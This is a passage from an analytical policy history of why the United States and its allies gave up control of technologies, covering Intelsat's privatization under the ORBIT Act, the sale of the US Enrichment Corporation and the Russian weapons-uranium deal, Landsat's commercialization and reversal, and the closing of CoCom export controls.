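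Of the six causes, this is closest to the fashion for privatization, though Reagan sold nothing in 1984 and the motivating belief was in competition rather than private ownership. Satellite technology helped make the change possible. *Telecommunications* (Hecker 2005), testimony for the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, explains that rising demand and cheaper equipment had made private global systems feasible by the 1980s.

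Relations with Moscow were still poor in 1984, so a fading Soviet threat does not explain why the opening came then. At a hearing in 1999, Senator Max Cleland called Intelsat a Western response to Sputnik that had outlived the Cold War, but by then the opening was fifteen years old. The Defense Department and the Central Intelligence Agency took part in the review of Orion's application and asked only for assurances that new systems would not impair defence communications.

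### Optical fibre and the end of the natural monopoly

Intelsat also competed with undersea cables, which had about 44,500 telephone circuits across the Atlantic in 1982, slightly more than Intelsat's 42,300. Intelsat was using only about half its capacity. In 1988 AT&T completed the first transoceanic cable made of optical fibre, which carries signals as light and has far more capacity than copper. Fimea and Mann had judged in 1986 that fibre was a more remote threat than private satellites. But by 1996, according to FCC figures that Katkin cites, fibre carried three times as much ordinary telephone traffic to and from the United States as satellites did, excluding traffic with Canada and Mexico.

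The cables did not result from Washington's satellite policy, so Intelsat would still have lost much of its telephone business in the 1990s if Reagan had refused Orion in 1984. Competition therefore explains what happened to Intelsat after 1988 much better than it explains the 1984 decision.

The change also weakened the main economic argument for Intelsat. In 1962, many in Washington thought satellite communication would be a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply than several can, usually because a supplier must spend a great deal before serving its first customer. A government has reason to own or regulate such a monopoly because an unregulated private owner would charge too much. In the mid-1990s, the White House's *Towards Competition in International Satellite Services* argued that this reason had largely disappeared.

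Its economists began with telephone calls on busy routes, where fibre was starting to undercut satellites and avoided the delay callers notice when a signal travels to orbit and back. They conceded that fibre could not replace satellites everywhere. Cables would not reach the interior of many poor countries for years, and a satellite remains the cheaper way to send one television signal to many places. But they argued that these remaining services did not need a single supplier either. As satellites became more powerful, ground antennas shrank, some to 18 inches across, and prices fell. Knowledge of how to run a satellite system had also spread beyond Intelsat.

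The economists concluded that the remaining barriers to competition were mostly artificial. Intelsat paid no taxes and was immune from competition law. It had satellites in 23 of roughly 180 positions in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator, and had registered plans for 31. Above all, governments and their telephone monopolies kept Intelsat's rivals out of national markets. Intelsat's managers wanted to expand into business networks and television, but the economists suggested that it should perhaps shrink.

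The economists showed that the market had room for more than one satellite operator, but they did not show that it had room for many. In 1999 the State Department, under the same President, told the Senate that the industry was likely to stay concentrated, because its fixed costs were very high and large operators had a significant cost advantage. In 2006 the privatized Intelsat bought PanAmSat.

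### Service to poor countries

The strongest objection to competition was that it could hurt the countries that only Intelsat would serve. Private companies could take the busy routes, and Intelsat would then have to raise prices for its remaining customers. By one estimate from 1984, more than half of Intelsat's 1,500 ground stations brought in less than a tenth of its revenue. Intelsat counted about sixty nations that benefited from its uniform rates.

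Critics doubted that the subsidy reached those who needed it. Cowhey and Aronson reported that many countries with little traffic were not poor, and that national telephone monopolies, especially in developing countries, added enormous markups to Intelsat's charges. Intelsat had also chosen low-power satellites, which needed large, expensive ground stations. This made it uneconomic to serve small users in developing countries, whom the uniform rates were partly meant to help.

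The White House economists added that the subsidy was probably worth little in cash, so rich countries could give the money directly or pay into a fund that bought service from the cheapest provider. Where private service was missing, they said, it was often because the government had never let private foreign companies in. Defenders of letting Intelsat grow said that it would have no monopoly power in its new markets and that its profits there would pay for service to poor countries. The economists found these claims contradictory, because a truly competitive market would leave no such profits.

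These were reasonable arguments about how to pay for service, but they depended on rich countries setting up the aid or the fund, which was not guaranteed. Senator John D. Rockefeller IV, from mountainous West Virginia, raised the same problem within the United States at the March 1999 hearing recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 376, Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (2002). He supported privatization, but he said that deregulation of railways, airlines and telephones had repeatedly left rural places without service. The FCC's witness replied only that he "would hope" some operators would have an incentive to serve them.

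The objection changed the terms of the sale but did not stop it. The members that relied on Intelsat got a treaty body to oversee their service, and 69 of them qualified for protected contracts because they were poor or had very few telephone lines. Intelsat's successor had to keep serving such customers at prices no higher than before, generally until 2013.

### The signatories as owners and gatekeepers

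A company that wanted to sell satellite service in a country needed a licence there, and often a connection to the national telephone network. According to one estimate in the White House paper, the Intelsat signatory controlled access to the local network in 86% of countries. Intelsat's owners could therefore often decide whether its rivals reached any customers. The paper also gives an estimate that 92% of governments had appointed their signatory to represent them in the Assembly of Parties, which was supposed to oversee the signatories.

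Intelsat's owners had a profitable arrangement to protect. They earned an average return of 15.9% a year on their capital from 1973 to 1991, and in 1994 Intelsat set a target of 20%. Most signatories also made a profit when they resold Intelsat's capacity at home. In the United States, only COMSAT could sell access to Intelsat. The general counsel of PanAmSat, a COMSAT competitor, told the Senate that the FCC had found an average COMSAT markup of 68% over what it paid Intelsat.

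These figures establish a conflict of interest, but it is less clear whether they meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Many of the signatories were government ministries, so it is hard to say who had captured whom. A rival satellite company accused Intelsat and COMSAT of boycotting competitors and delaying the consultations that Article XIV(d) required. An American appeals court found in 1991 that the law gave Intelsat and COMSAT immunity, so it never ruled on whether the accusations were true.

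This influence mostly worked to preserve the monopoly, so it does not explain why the owners voted to give up the treaty organization in 1999 and 2000. One reason is that governments across the world had been selling their telephone companies. By 2000, private signatories held about 70% of Intelsat, and eighty state-owned signatories held the rest. A private telephone company had less reason than a ministry to value an intergovernmental body for its own sake, and more reason to want shares it could sell. The push to privatize Intelsat therefore came from its owners as well as from Washington.

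### Why Intelsat's managers wanted to leave the treaty

Intelsat began reviewing its structure in 1993. The options ranged from small changes, such as separating a member's investment from its use of the system, to full privatization. By 1999 its Board of Governors had concluded that the intergovernmental form could not last beyond the medium term, and it gave seven reasons:

- Its cumbersome structure kept prices from following the market.
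- Owners had unlimited liability, which made them cautious.
- Decisions were slow, and competitors could watch them being made.
- Intelsat could not raise money by selling shares to the public.
- A member's investment depended on its use of the system.
- Intelsat could do little with its intellectual property.
- Governments decided who could distribute its services.

Conny Kullman, the director general, made a similar case to Congress in 1998. Intelsat had to serve every point on the globe and reach decisions by consensus among 143 members. Unlike its competitors, it also could not sell finished services directly to customers.

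Kullman was chief executive-designate when he testified and later ran the private company, a position in which a manager might shape a sale to suit himself. But the State Department told the Senate that members had elected him on a platform of privatization, so they knew what he intended. The review had also begun years earlier. The chief executive of Lockheed Martin's telecommunications arm cited Intelsat's steadily falling market share as evidence of its handicaps. He had an interest too, because Lockheed Martin was buying COMSAT, but nobody disputed that Intelsat was losing telephone traffic to fibre.

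Intelsat's competitors also wanted privatization, but to remove the advantages they thought the treaty gave it. PanAmSat warned that a single private Intelsat would be an unregulated monopoly, and asked Congress to split it into two companies of similar size. The State Department rejected a split because it had found no support for one among the other members. In March 1998 the members had agreed only to spin off part of the business, as a company called New Skies Satellites.

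### The ORBIT Act

In 1998 the House of Representatives voted 403 to 16 for a bill to force privatization, but the Senate did not take it up. In 1999 Intelsat's own Assembly of Parties resolved to turn it into a private company. The State Department told Congress that this made legislation unnecessary and that other governments might resent such a law. Congress passed the ORBIT Act anyway in March 2000.

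Congress could not dissolve an international organization, so it used the American market as leverage. The State Department estimated that Americans accounted for nearly half of the world's use of satellite services. *Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act* (1999), the Senate Commerce Committee's report on the bill, states explicitly that the bill withheld direct access to the American market as an incentive to privatize quickly. The Act set the following conditions, each aimed at an advantage that Intelsat's competitors resented.

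| What the Act required | What Intelsat or its owners would lose |
|---|---|
| A successor organized as an ordinary company under one country's law | Treaty status |
| No special legal privileges | Exemption from taxes, lawsuits and orders to produce documents |
| A public sale of shares to dilute the signatories' ownership | Owners who could keep rivals out of their home markets |
| No shares for the treaty body that remained | A way for governments to steer the company as owners |
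| Future orbital positions obtained through a national licensing authority | A separate route to positions in orbit |
| An end to consultations under Article XIV(d) | The power to object to rival satellites |

If Intelsat complied, it could enter the domestic American market, including television broadcast directly to homes. Until then, it could not expand its services to the United States. If it missed the deadlines, it would lose most of its existing services there, apart from core telephone service and occasional television. An earlier Senate version would have withdrawn the United States from Intelsat.

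Other members wanted American customers. The State Department reported that several signatories had said privatization might be less urgent if they could sell Intelsat capacity in the United States without going through COMSAT. This is unusually direct evidence of motive, because the signatories named something that would have weakened their own interest in privatization. But the department thought privatization had enough momentum that direct access would do little to slow it.

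The Act probably influenced the terms of privatization more than its date. Before the Act passed, Kullman had already committed himself to finishing by 2001, and the company that would inherit the satellites had applied for American licences in January 2000, two months earlier. The FCC, unlike the State Department, believed that a law would speed things up. It may have been partly right, because when the Assembly made its decision in 1999, it knew how the House had voted the year before. No record shows how much the threat of legislation mattered compared with lost business. But Congress and the competitors who lobbied it had a large influence on the requirements to dilute the signatories' ownership and end the consultations.

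A shortage of public money played little part in Intelsat's privatization. Intelsat had paid its owners well, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Senate bill would bring the U.S. Treasury no revenue. Intelsat did face a milder financial pressure, as its managers found it hard to get signatories to commit new capital in a competitive market.

### From treaty organization to private equity

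In November 2000 the Assembly unanimously approved the terms, and on 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to Intelsat Ltd., a holding company in Bermuda. An American subsidiary held the licences for the existing fleet. The signatories became ordinary shareholders, with stakes proportional to their old investments.

Congress had required Intelsat to sell shares to the public, but the sale never took place. Congress postponed the deadline, then changed the law in October 2004 to accept a private sale instead. Four investors bought the company on 28 January 2005 for $3 billion in cash and took on about $2 billion of debt. In July 2005, Satellite News' *With ORBIT Act Restrictions Lifted, Will Consolidation Follow?* quoted an Intelsat executive who called the company "100 percent owned by private equity."

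The treaty organization survived as ITSO, which has no satellites. Its survival makes Intelsat hard to classify in datasets of international organizations that ended. ITSO is responsible for making sure the company keeps its promises to serve every country without discrimination and to protect the poorer ones. Some developing countries worried that these promises would protect them less than part-ownership of the satellites had. Katkin concluded in 2005 that the risk to them was small, partly because the company's obligations would survive its bankruptcy.

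Privatization also gave the United States more legal power over the fleet. No national authority had licensed Intelsat's satellites before, but the successor company was subject to the FCC and American trade law. Governments that had once shared control now had to worry that Washington might order the company to cut off a country it disliked. Katkin thought this unlikely because American law strongly protected worldwide service and World Trade Organization commitments would make that law hard to change. The sale also helped the American military. In 2002 and 2003, defence officials had objected to using Intelsat's satellites because countries such as Iraq and Iran owned part of the system, and the Act's limits on signatory ownership removed the problem.

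### Inmarsat

Inmarsat, a similar organization with 86 member governments, provided satellite communication for ships, including distress calls. Like Intelsat, it faced new competitors, its owners had unlimited liability, and it made decisions slowly. In 1995 it created a private affiliate for hand-held satellite phones, and in April 1999 it privatized the rest of its business.

Inmarsat's members kept a small intergovernmental body to oversee the global maritime distress and safety system. The American government asked Congress for permission to remain a member, chiefly to protect the interests of the Coast Guard and other maritime users. The body had a narrower task than ITSO because it oversaw a single safety service, while ITSO had to define and defend a general duty to connect every country at a fair price.

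Inmarsat's members finished privatizing the organization eleven months before Congress passed the ORBIT Act. American diplomats had spent years pressing for this, but they had no statute threatening to close the American market. This makes it more likely that Intelsat would also have become a private company without the Act, though perhaps a little later and on terms that suited its signatories better.

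## Selling state technology: uranium enrichment and Landsat

Budget pressure had little to do with the privatization of Intelsat, but supporters of two US government sales said the Treasury would gain from them. In 1985 a private company took over Landsat, a series of satellites that survey the Earth's land surface, and in 1998 the government sold its uranium enrichment business. Many of these supporters also believed that the government should not run commercial businesses at all. The accounts and timing of the two sales help to separate these motives.

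### Thirty years of proposals

Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that splits in reactors and bombs. Enrichment raises that share to 3 to 5% for most power reactors, or to more than 90% for weapons. When the military stopped needing more enriched uranium in the 1960s, the government's plants switched to enriching uranium for power stations, and for some years they had almost no competitors outside the Soviet bloc.

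President Richard Nixon announced in 1969 that the Atomic Energy Commission would run enrichment as a separate enterprise, with the aim of selling it. In 1975 Gerald Ford asked Congress to let private firms build the next plant with federal guarantees, but the Senate shelved his bill. Jimmy Carter decided the government should build the plant, and Ronald Reagan's administration abandoned it unfinished in 1985.

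By then European and Soviet suppliers were taking customers from the US enrichment business. Shelby Brewer, who ran the Energy Department's civilian nuclear programmes in Reagan's first term, later testified that the business had come close to insolvency and that the experience convinced him to run it like a private firm. He was speaking at a House Commerce Committee hearing on what went wrong after the business was sold, published as *Privatization of the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* (2000). The Energy Policy Act of 1992 moved the business into a government-owned company, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), which began work in July 1993. A 1996 law authorized the sale, Bill Clinton approved it in July 1997, and investors bought the shares on 28 July 1998.

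William Timbers, USEC's chief executive, told the committee that privatization had been an objective of six administrations and fourteen Congresses, so the idea cannot by itself explain why the sale came in 1998. Competition explains the 1992 law fairly well, because the department was losing business to outside suppliers, but it explains the sale less well, because a government-owned company could have competed too. Joseph Stiglitz, who chaired Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers and opposed the sale, testified that moving enrichment from the department to a government-owned company had already produced most of the efficiency gains people hoped for from private ownership.

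### The terms of the sale

The government received nearly $1.9 billion from privatizing USEC. Investors paid almost $1.4 billion for the shares, and USEC borrowed another $500 million and paid it to the government. Timbers said taxpayers received more than $3 billion, but his figure apparently includes about $1.2 billion in cash that USEC already held in Treasury accounts.

Before the sale, the government had given the company a great deal to make it viable. GAO's *Implications of the U.S. Purchase of Russian Highly Enriched Uranium* (2000), an audit for Congress, lists the main items:

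- about 73 million pounds of natural uranium, nearly 43 million of them in April and May 1998
- the rights to a laser enrichment process on which the Energy Department had spent more than $1.7 billion
- a lease on the two enrichment plants, in Kentucky and Ohio, at a nominal rent
- electricity, the largest production cost, at an average of less than 2 cents per kilowatt-hour
- contracts with power companies worth $7.4 billion up to 2009

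The government also kept almost all the liability for cleaning up the plants. Stiglitz objected that anyone can sell uranium, and that without the stockpile the business had fetched only about $900 million. He added that the uranium had also raised the bankers' commissions, which usually depend on the total price. Brewer thought the stockpile was worth less than the usual estimate of $1 billion, because the market price would collapse if the company sold the uranium quickly.

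The 1996 law set four aims for the sale and put the money last.

| Aim | What had happened by mid-2001 |
|---|---|
| Long-term viability of the company | The share price had fallen from $14.25 to $5.19 by October 2000, and both main rating agencies had cut the company's debt below investment grade |
| Continued operation of the government's enrichment plants | The Ohio plant had stopped enriching uranium in May 2001 |
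| A reliable, economical domestic source of uranium mining, conversion and enrichment | American mines produced 4.6 million pounds in 1999, down from 6 million in 1995, and the only conversion plant handled a quarter less in 1999 than in 1998 |
| The highest proceeds consistent with the other aims | The Treasury had received $1.9 billion |

USEC was only partly responsible for this. World demand for enrichment had dropped, and Russian material was adding to the uranium supply. But the company sold more and more of its government uranium while the price fell, and its revenue from those sales rose from $25.9 million in 1997 to $101.6 million in 2000.

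To protect the plants, the Treasury had made an agreement that barred USEC from closing either one before 2005 unless the company lost its investment-grade credit rating. In February 2000 USEC announced lower earnings, a smaller dividend and a plan to buy back its own shares, and a rating agency downgraded it the next day. In June USEC announced that the Ohio plant would stop enriching uranium. Richard Miller, an analyst for the plant workers' union, accused the company of engineering the downgrade, but he inferred this from the sequence of events and had no direct proof.

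The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also had a duty to check that USEC remained a reliable domestic supplier. The commission's strongest sanction was to withdraw the certificate that let the plants run, which would have ended the domestic supply it was supposed to protect. For that reason, its chairman decided against any such action in September 2000.

### The Russian weapons uranium

In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 metric tons of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads over twenty years, for about $12 billion. Russia would dilute the uranium to reactor grade before shipping it, and power companies would cover the cost by buying the fuel. The revenue would help support Russia's nuclear cities. American officials feared that weapons material or expertise from those cities might reach other governments or terrorists. The United States made USEC its agent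 for the purchase.

USEC would therefore buy from a competitor what it could make itself. Falkenrath (1996) showed in *The HEU Deal and the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* how this would reduce its profits. USEC could produce a separative work unit, the industry's measure of enrichment, for about $60, thanks to implicit government subsidies, but had to pay Russia $82. Each Russian unit it resold therefore reduced its profit by about $22. The purchase also financed a rival and left USEC's own plants idle more often. Falkenrath blamed the officials who had given the managers this job, not the managers, who had a duty to seek profit. He argued that the government could order a company it owned to accept lower profits, whereas private shareholders would resist.

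The conflict appeared while the government still owned USEC. In July 1996 Russia offered to deliver fuel from 18 tons of weapons uranium in the following year, and USEC agreed to take only 12. Thomas Neff, an MIT researcher who had first proposed the Russian purchase in 1991, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security* that USEC asked American officials to approve the 12 tons without telling them about the larger offer. Stiglitz testified that USEC had even paid "hush money" to keep its agreement with Russia secret. Public ownership was evidently not enough to align the company with national policy, but it let officials correct the company once they found out, and an amended contract that November restored the 18 tons.

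The sale of USEC also complicated Russia's efforts to sell natural uranium. The value of diluted weapons uranium comes partly from its enrichment and partly from the natural uranium it replaces. After 1996 USEC paid Russia only for the enrichment, and Russia had to sell an equivalent amount of natural uranium itself. On 2 June 1998 Russia reached a preliminary agreement to sell this uranium to three Western companies. Four weeks later USEC's share prospectus disclosed plans to sell more than 60 million pounds of its own uranium by 2005, and the three companies told Russia that the agreement would need revising.

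Neff had warned the State Department and the National Security Council about this in May. Senator Pete Domenici, a co-author of the 1996 law, wrote to the national security adviser on 26 June that the uranium sales could reduce Russia's incentive to continue. The Treasury filed the prospectus three days later. In September Boris Yeltsin told Clinton he was about to announce the end of the agreement, and in October Congress voted $325 million to buy the natural uranium from the 1997 and 1998 deliveries. The sale did not cause all of Russia's difficulties. American and European trade restrictions limited Russia's sales, and it refused to sell below a minimum price when the market fell.

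In 1999 USEC threatened to resign as agent unless the government paid it $200 million, complaining that falling market prices had reduced its profit on the Russian fuel. The Energy Secretary replied that its true need "may be much lower, or zero", and USEC stayed on without the money. GAO found that the company had not been losing money on the fuel, but had earned less than it expected at the time of the sale.

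The auditors' findings were mixed. USEC had paid Russia on time, and officials at three agencies considered its performance satisfactory. By October 2000 Russia had diluted about 103 tons. But the government committee that oversaw the agreement kept no minutes and had no plan for replacing USEC, although the President had ordered it to make one.

By 2001 the dispute was about price. In *Decision Time for the HEU Deal*, Neff calculated that under USEC's proposed new formula, the company would have paid Russia about $73 a unit and resold the fuel for about $105. He expected Russia to abandon an agreement on those terms. Philip Sewell, a USEC vice president, replied in *A Response to Thomas Neff's 'Decision Time for the HEU Deal'* that the government routinely relies on private firms to build its weapons, so using one to dispose of them was not contradictory. He wrote that USEC had sought official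 approval for every significant step, and that Neff had left out the cost of transport and of holding stocks against interruptions, which Sewell blamed on Russia. He described the proposed discount as modest.

Sewell's comparison with weapons contractors leaves out an important difference, which is that a submarine builder does not also earn money by keeping submarines off the market. Still, critics in the 1990s had expected USEC to want less Russian uranium because its own production was cheaper, but as its costs rose and it closed a plant, it came to depend on the Russian fuel and wanted it at a low price. Neff himself had concluded by 2001 that USEC could hardly survive without it. Selling USEC did not destroy the agreement, and Russia completed deliveries from all 500 tons in December 2013, but it took public money and repeated intervention by senior officials to keep the agreement going.

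### The managers and the laser process

As an Energy Department official, Sewell had negotiated the first contract with Russia in May 1993, when everyone expected USEC to take over the contract. It let the buyer postpone payment for the natural uranium, possibly until 2013. Sewell joined USEC a few months later. Neff saw this as part of a pattern in which officials, some of whom later worked for the company, favoured its profits over the Russian agreement.

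Congress had also made USEC's managers responsible for the privatization plan, which they wrote with the investment bank J.P. Morgan. In 1995 GAO urged the administration to rely less on the managers. Other firms wanted to buy the whole company, but the board chose a public offering of shares, which left the managers in charge. Timbers's salary was about $350,000 before the sale. His pay package afterward came to $2.48 million, according to press reports that Representative Ted Strickland cited at the hearing.

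The promise of cheap laser enrichment was central to the case for an independent company. According to Miller, who quoted from transcripts of board meetings, two rival bidders had doubted that the laser process would work. The J.P. Morgan adviser dismissed them as "professional board spookers", and the chairman asked Timbers for an opinion instead of commissioning an independent review. The chairman also refused one member's request for a national security briefing before the board's final vote on the share price, which was three to one with one abstention. In June 1999, less than a year after the sale, USEC stopped developing the laser process, on which it had spent more than $100 million since becoming private.

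The USEC record comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture than the Intelsat record does, because insiders had a motive and took documented steps that influenced the result. But in 1992, before USEC had any managers, Congress had already planned for a sale. Capture therefore helps explain why the government chose a public offering and gave the company so much uranium, but not why it decided to sell.

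### Whether the Treasury gained

In 1995 GAO compared selling USEC with keeping it. According to Falkenrath, GAO estimated that the company's future cash flows were worth $2.8 billion to $3.5 billion to the government, while a sale would bring in only $1.7 billion to $2.2 billion. The gap came mainly from the discount rate, the rate used to mark down money that will arrive later. GAO valued public ownership using the government's cost of borrowing, while private investors want a higher return and so pay less today for the same future profits.

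Supporters of the sale could answer that investors demand a higher return because they bear a risk, and that taxpayers bear the same risk if the government keeps the company. Later events support this argument. USEC's gross profit fell from $522.6 million in 1995 to $233.6 million in 2000. A government-owned USEC would have faced much the same market, so GAO's value for keeping it was probably too high. The Treasury had sold at a good time, since by October 2000 the fall in the share price had cost investors about $900 million of the $1.4 billion they had paid.

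But public costs continued after the sale. Besides the $325 million for Russian uranium, the Energy Department announced in October 2000 that it would spend $630 million, partly to keep the Ohio plant ready to restart. Together these sums equal half the sale proceeds, although the government would have borne some of the cost as the plant's owner. It is hard to say whether the Treasury gained overall, and any gain was small compared with what supporters claimed.

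The government may have made the sale partly for the money, even if it brought little lasting benefit. Stiglitz called Clinton's commitment to balance the budget one of the sale's driving forces. He thought selling an asset for this purpose made no economic sense, because it raises revenue in one year and gives it up in later years. Budget officials pressed hard for the sale. The timing also fits the budget fight between Clinton and the Republican Congress elected in 1994. The 1996 law was part of a large spending act, and Clinton approved the sale eleven days before he signed the Balanced Budget Act of 1997. The government sold its Elk Hills oil field in California in February 1998, under another 1996 law.

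An actual shortage of money explains the sale poorly. The fiscal year of the sale ended with the first federal surplus since 1969, and nobody stopped the sale when the deficit disappeared. The contest over the budget probably triggered it, by giving politicians a reason to finish in the late 1990s what others had only proposed. The long-standing belief that government should not sell enrichment helped make the sale possible, as did the 1992 law that turned a branch of a department into a company investors could buy.

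### The return of public money to enrichment

After giving up on lasers, USEC turned to centrifuges, which use far less electricity than its old plants. It started from designs the Energy Department had developed before 1985, but it could not finance a commercial plant and failed to get a $2 billion federal loan guarantee. It stopped enriching uranium at the Kentucky plant in 2013, filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 and emerged that September under a new name, Centrus Energy. The only commercial enrichment plant still working in the United States belonged to the European company Urenco.

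In 2019 the Energy Department hired Centrus to build a small set of centrifuges in Ohio, at a cost of up to $115 million. Congress provided much more after Russia, which was supplying about a quarter of the enrichment for American reactors, invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2024 Congress banned imports of Russian enriched uranium, with waivers until 2028, and set aside about $2.7 billion for domestic production. In January 2026 the department divided that money equally among a Centrus subsidiary, an American start-up called General Matter and the French company Orano. The total is larger than the proceeds of the 1998 sale in nominal dollars, but smaller after inflation.

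### Landsat

NASA launched the first Landsat satellite in 1972. In 1979 President Carter assigned the system to the government's weather agency, NOAA, and made private operation an eventual goal. Reagan's administration wanted a transfer much sooner. In 1983 it also proposed selling the weather satellites, but Congress forbade that sale. Congress passed the Land Remote-Sensing Commercialization Act in 1984, and in 1985 EOSAT, a joint venture of RCA and Hughes, won the right to sell Landsat's pictures. The government kept ownership of the two satellites in orbit and went on paying to operate them. It also promised about $250 million, plus launches, towards two new satellites.

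EOSAT raised prices, and a full image from the newest sensor eventually cost about $4,400. The 1984 Act required the company to offer data to everyone on the same terms, so it could not give universities a discount. Many researchers bought fewer images or none. EOSAT also tended to record images it expected to sell, which left gaps in the archive that scientists use to study changes on land. Government agencies remained among the largest buyers.

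The sale saved the government little money, because it was still paying for the satellites and its agencies were buying the pictures at higher prices. It reduced spending mainly by withholding the subsidy it had promised, and EOSAT stopped work on the new satellites for a time. In 1989 NOAA ran out of operating money and told the company to prepare to switch the satellites off, but the White House then found emergency funds.

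Saving money was a real motive for Reagan's budget officials, who wanted to avoid paying for more satellites. But the attempt to sell the weather satellites suggests that belief in privatization also mattered, because the government would have remained almost their only customer and would have had to buy back its own forecasts. The change of government from Carter to Reagan was the most likely trigger, because the transfer sped up then although the technology and its customers had barely changed. The French satellite SPOT, which became Landsat's main competitor, did not reach orbit until 1986.

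Congress repealed the 1984 Act in October 1992. By then the American military had used Landsat images in the Gulf War, and scientists were asking for cheaper data to study the global environment. In the new law, Congress stated that the cost of the images had impeded research and that full commercialization was not achievable in the foreseeable future. The law returned future satellites to government management and kept private operation only as a long-term goal. EOSAT's Landsat 6 failed to reach orbit in 1993. The government launched Landsat 7 in 1999 and sold its images for about $600 each. In 2008 it made the whole archive free. Users had bought about 25,000 images in the best year of sales, and they went on to download roughly a million in a year.

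### Why one sale was easier to reverse

Landsat is the clearer reversal because the government took back control of the system and owns the satellites today. The government also resumed funding enrichment, but the companies that received the money remained private. Strickland and Miller argued in 2000 for returning enrichment to government ownership, but Congress did not take up the idea.

The government had given up less with Landsat. It still owned the working satellites, so Congress only had to change the law and pay for the next one. The government also owned the enrichment plants that USEC leased, but they were about fifty years old and too expensive to run. Buying back the company would have given the government neither a modern plant nor a proven replacement. By the 2020s it was paying to rebuild the enrichment industry, and private firms already held much of the necessary equipment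 and expertise.

In both cases the government acted when it needed the technology for its own purposes. After the Gulf War the armed forces wanted a secure supply of images. The government also wanted American enrichment, partly because its nonproliferation commitments ruled out foreign enrichment technology for reactors that make tritium for nuclear weapons. Dependence on Russia then made that need urgent. Politicians first proposed the original sale when Soviet power was growing, so the end of the Cold War did little to prompt it. The renewed Russian threat did a great deal to restore government funding.

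## Export controls: CoCom and encryption

Two reasons for giving up control, a fading threat and the spread of the technology, are easier to tell apart in export controls than in enrichment or Landsat, because the government had nothing to sell. CoCom, the Western committee on exports to the Soviet bloc, closed a little over two years after the Soviet Union broke up. The main American controls on encryption lasted until January 2000, and the officials who defended them believed the danger was growing.

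### Three lists and a veto

The United States and its allies set up CoCom in 1949. It eventually had 17 members: every NATO country except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. No treaty bound them. *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (Lipson 1999) describes a staff of about 20 and weekly consultations in a basement room in an annex of the American embassy in Paris.

The members kept one list for atomic energy, one for munitions and one for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The dual-use list, called the Industrial List, covered goods such as computers and machine tools and caused most of the arguments. Members had to agree unanimously to add or remove an item, or to let any member sell a listed item to a communist country. Grimmett (2006), in *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*, points out that this gave each government a veto over the others' exports,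 and that the United States was the most likely to use it. CoCom could not enforce its decisions. Each government applied them through its own laws, and some tried much harder than others.

The unanimity rule also made the lists hard to shorten. In the 1980s the US Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that, as the *Economist* noted, "could be bought by anybody at a thousand different places."

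### Leaks in the 1970s and 1980s

Large amounts of Western technology reached the Soviet Union long before CoCom closed. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for today's controls on China, gives many examples. During the détente of the 1970s, members asked for thousands of exceptions a year. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state firm, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused to sell until it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment. The Defense Department calculated that Soviet efforts to acquire technology cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

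Washington responded by tightening the controls. From the late 1970s the Defense Department tried to restrict the know-how for making advanced products as well as the products. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, American officials pressed the other members for stricter limits on computers. Leaks alone were evidently not enough to end CoCom while its members still feared the Soviet Union.

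Stealing a machine also does less to spread a technology if the thief cannot build another, and Soviet factories had trouble copying what they acquired. By the time their engineers had reproduced a Western production line, Western firms had usually moved on to newer technology. At one chemical plant, managers made the British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise. Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet use of Western technology, concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities, despite its gaps.

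Governments removed some goods from the control lists because the technology had spread. In July 1989, four months before the Berlin Wall fell, Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher lifted American controls on common personal computers because foreign firms were selling equivalents, although the Defense Department objected. Relaxations like this one shortened the lists but left CoCom and its veto in place.

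### The decision to close

The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), an expert panel's review of American export controls, noted that the Soviet Union still had most of its weapons. The panel thought the threat had diminished because the political system that governed their use had changed. It discussed the rapid spread of technology and American competitiveness separately, as economic challenges. It wanted far fewer controls on exports to the Soviet bloc, and thought the West should now encourage investment and technology transfer in Eastern Europe.

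CoCom's members had already agreed, in June 1990, to drop about a quarter of the categories on the Industrial List and to replace the rest with a shorter "core list", which took effect in September 1991. A British Foreign Office official told the National Academies panel that CoCom would lose credibility with British business unless it identified the technologies that it both should and could control. He wanted a list built from scratch, with no more than 12 categories.

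After the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, the members had reasons to end the embargo as well as shorten it. Lipson puts most weight on the American view that the embargo was slowing both Russia's conversion of arms factories to civilian work and the growth of markets in Russia and China. He also lists concern about national competitiveness and a feeling that the United States dominated the committee.

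Accounts differ on who first pushed to end CoCom. The American delegation to CoCom's successor credited talks between Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin in Vancouver in April 1993, while the journalist Michael Lelyveld wrote that Germany had demanded CoCom's end once the Soviet Union broke up. If Lelyveld is right, the demand came from a member that might have been expected to resist, because it was among the nearest to the remaining danger. Russian troops did not finish leaving eastern Germany until August 1994.

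On 16 November 1993, representatives of the 17 states agreed in The Hague to end CoCom. From January 1994 each government decided for itself what to license, and no member could veto another's exports. CoCom closed on 31 March 1994. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's chronology, the members agreed to keep using CoCom's lists as the basis for their national controls until they had a replacement.

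### The commercial disputes

The allies had argued about trade with the East throughout CoCom's existence, and one could see its closure as a victory for the exporters. West Germany in particular had treated economic cooperation with the East as part of its security, a policy that a background study for the National Academies traces to a 1967 NATO report. According to the study, trade sanctions would have hurt the European Community far more than the United States, and one estimate it cites found that they would have done more economic damage to the Community than to the Soviet Union. European governments also resented Washington's use of technology controls to punish Soviet behaviour unrelated to military technology. American attempts to apply sanctions to European firms caused open quarrels in NATO.

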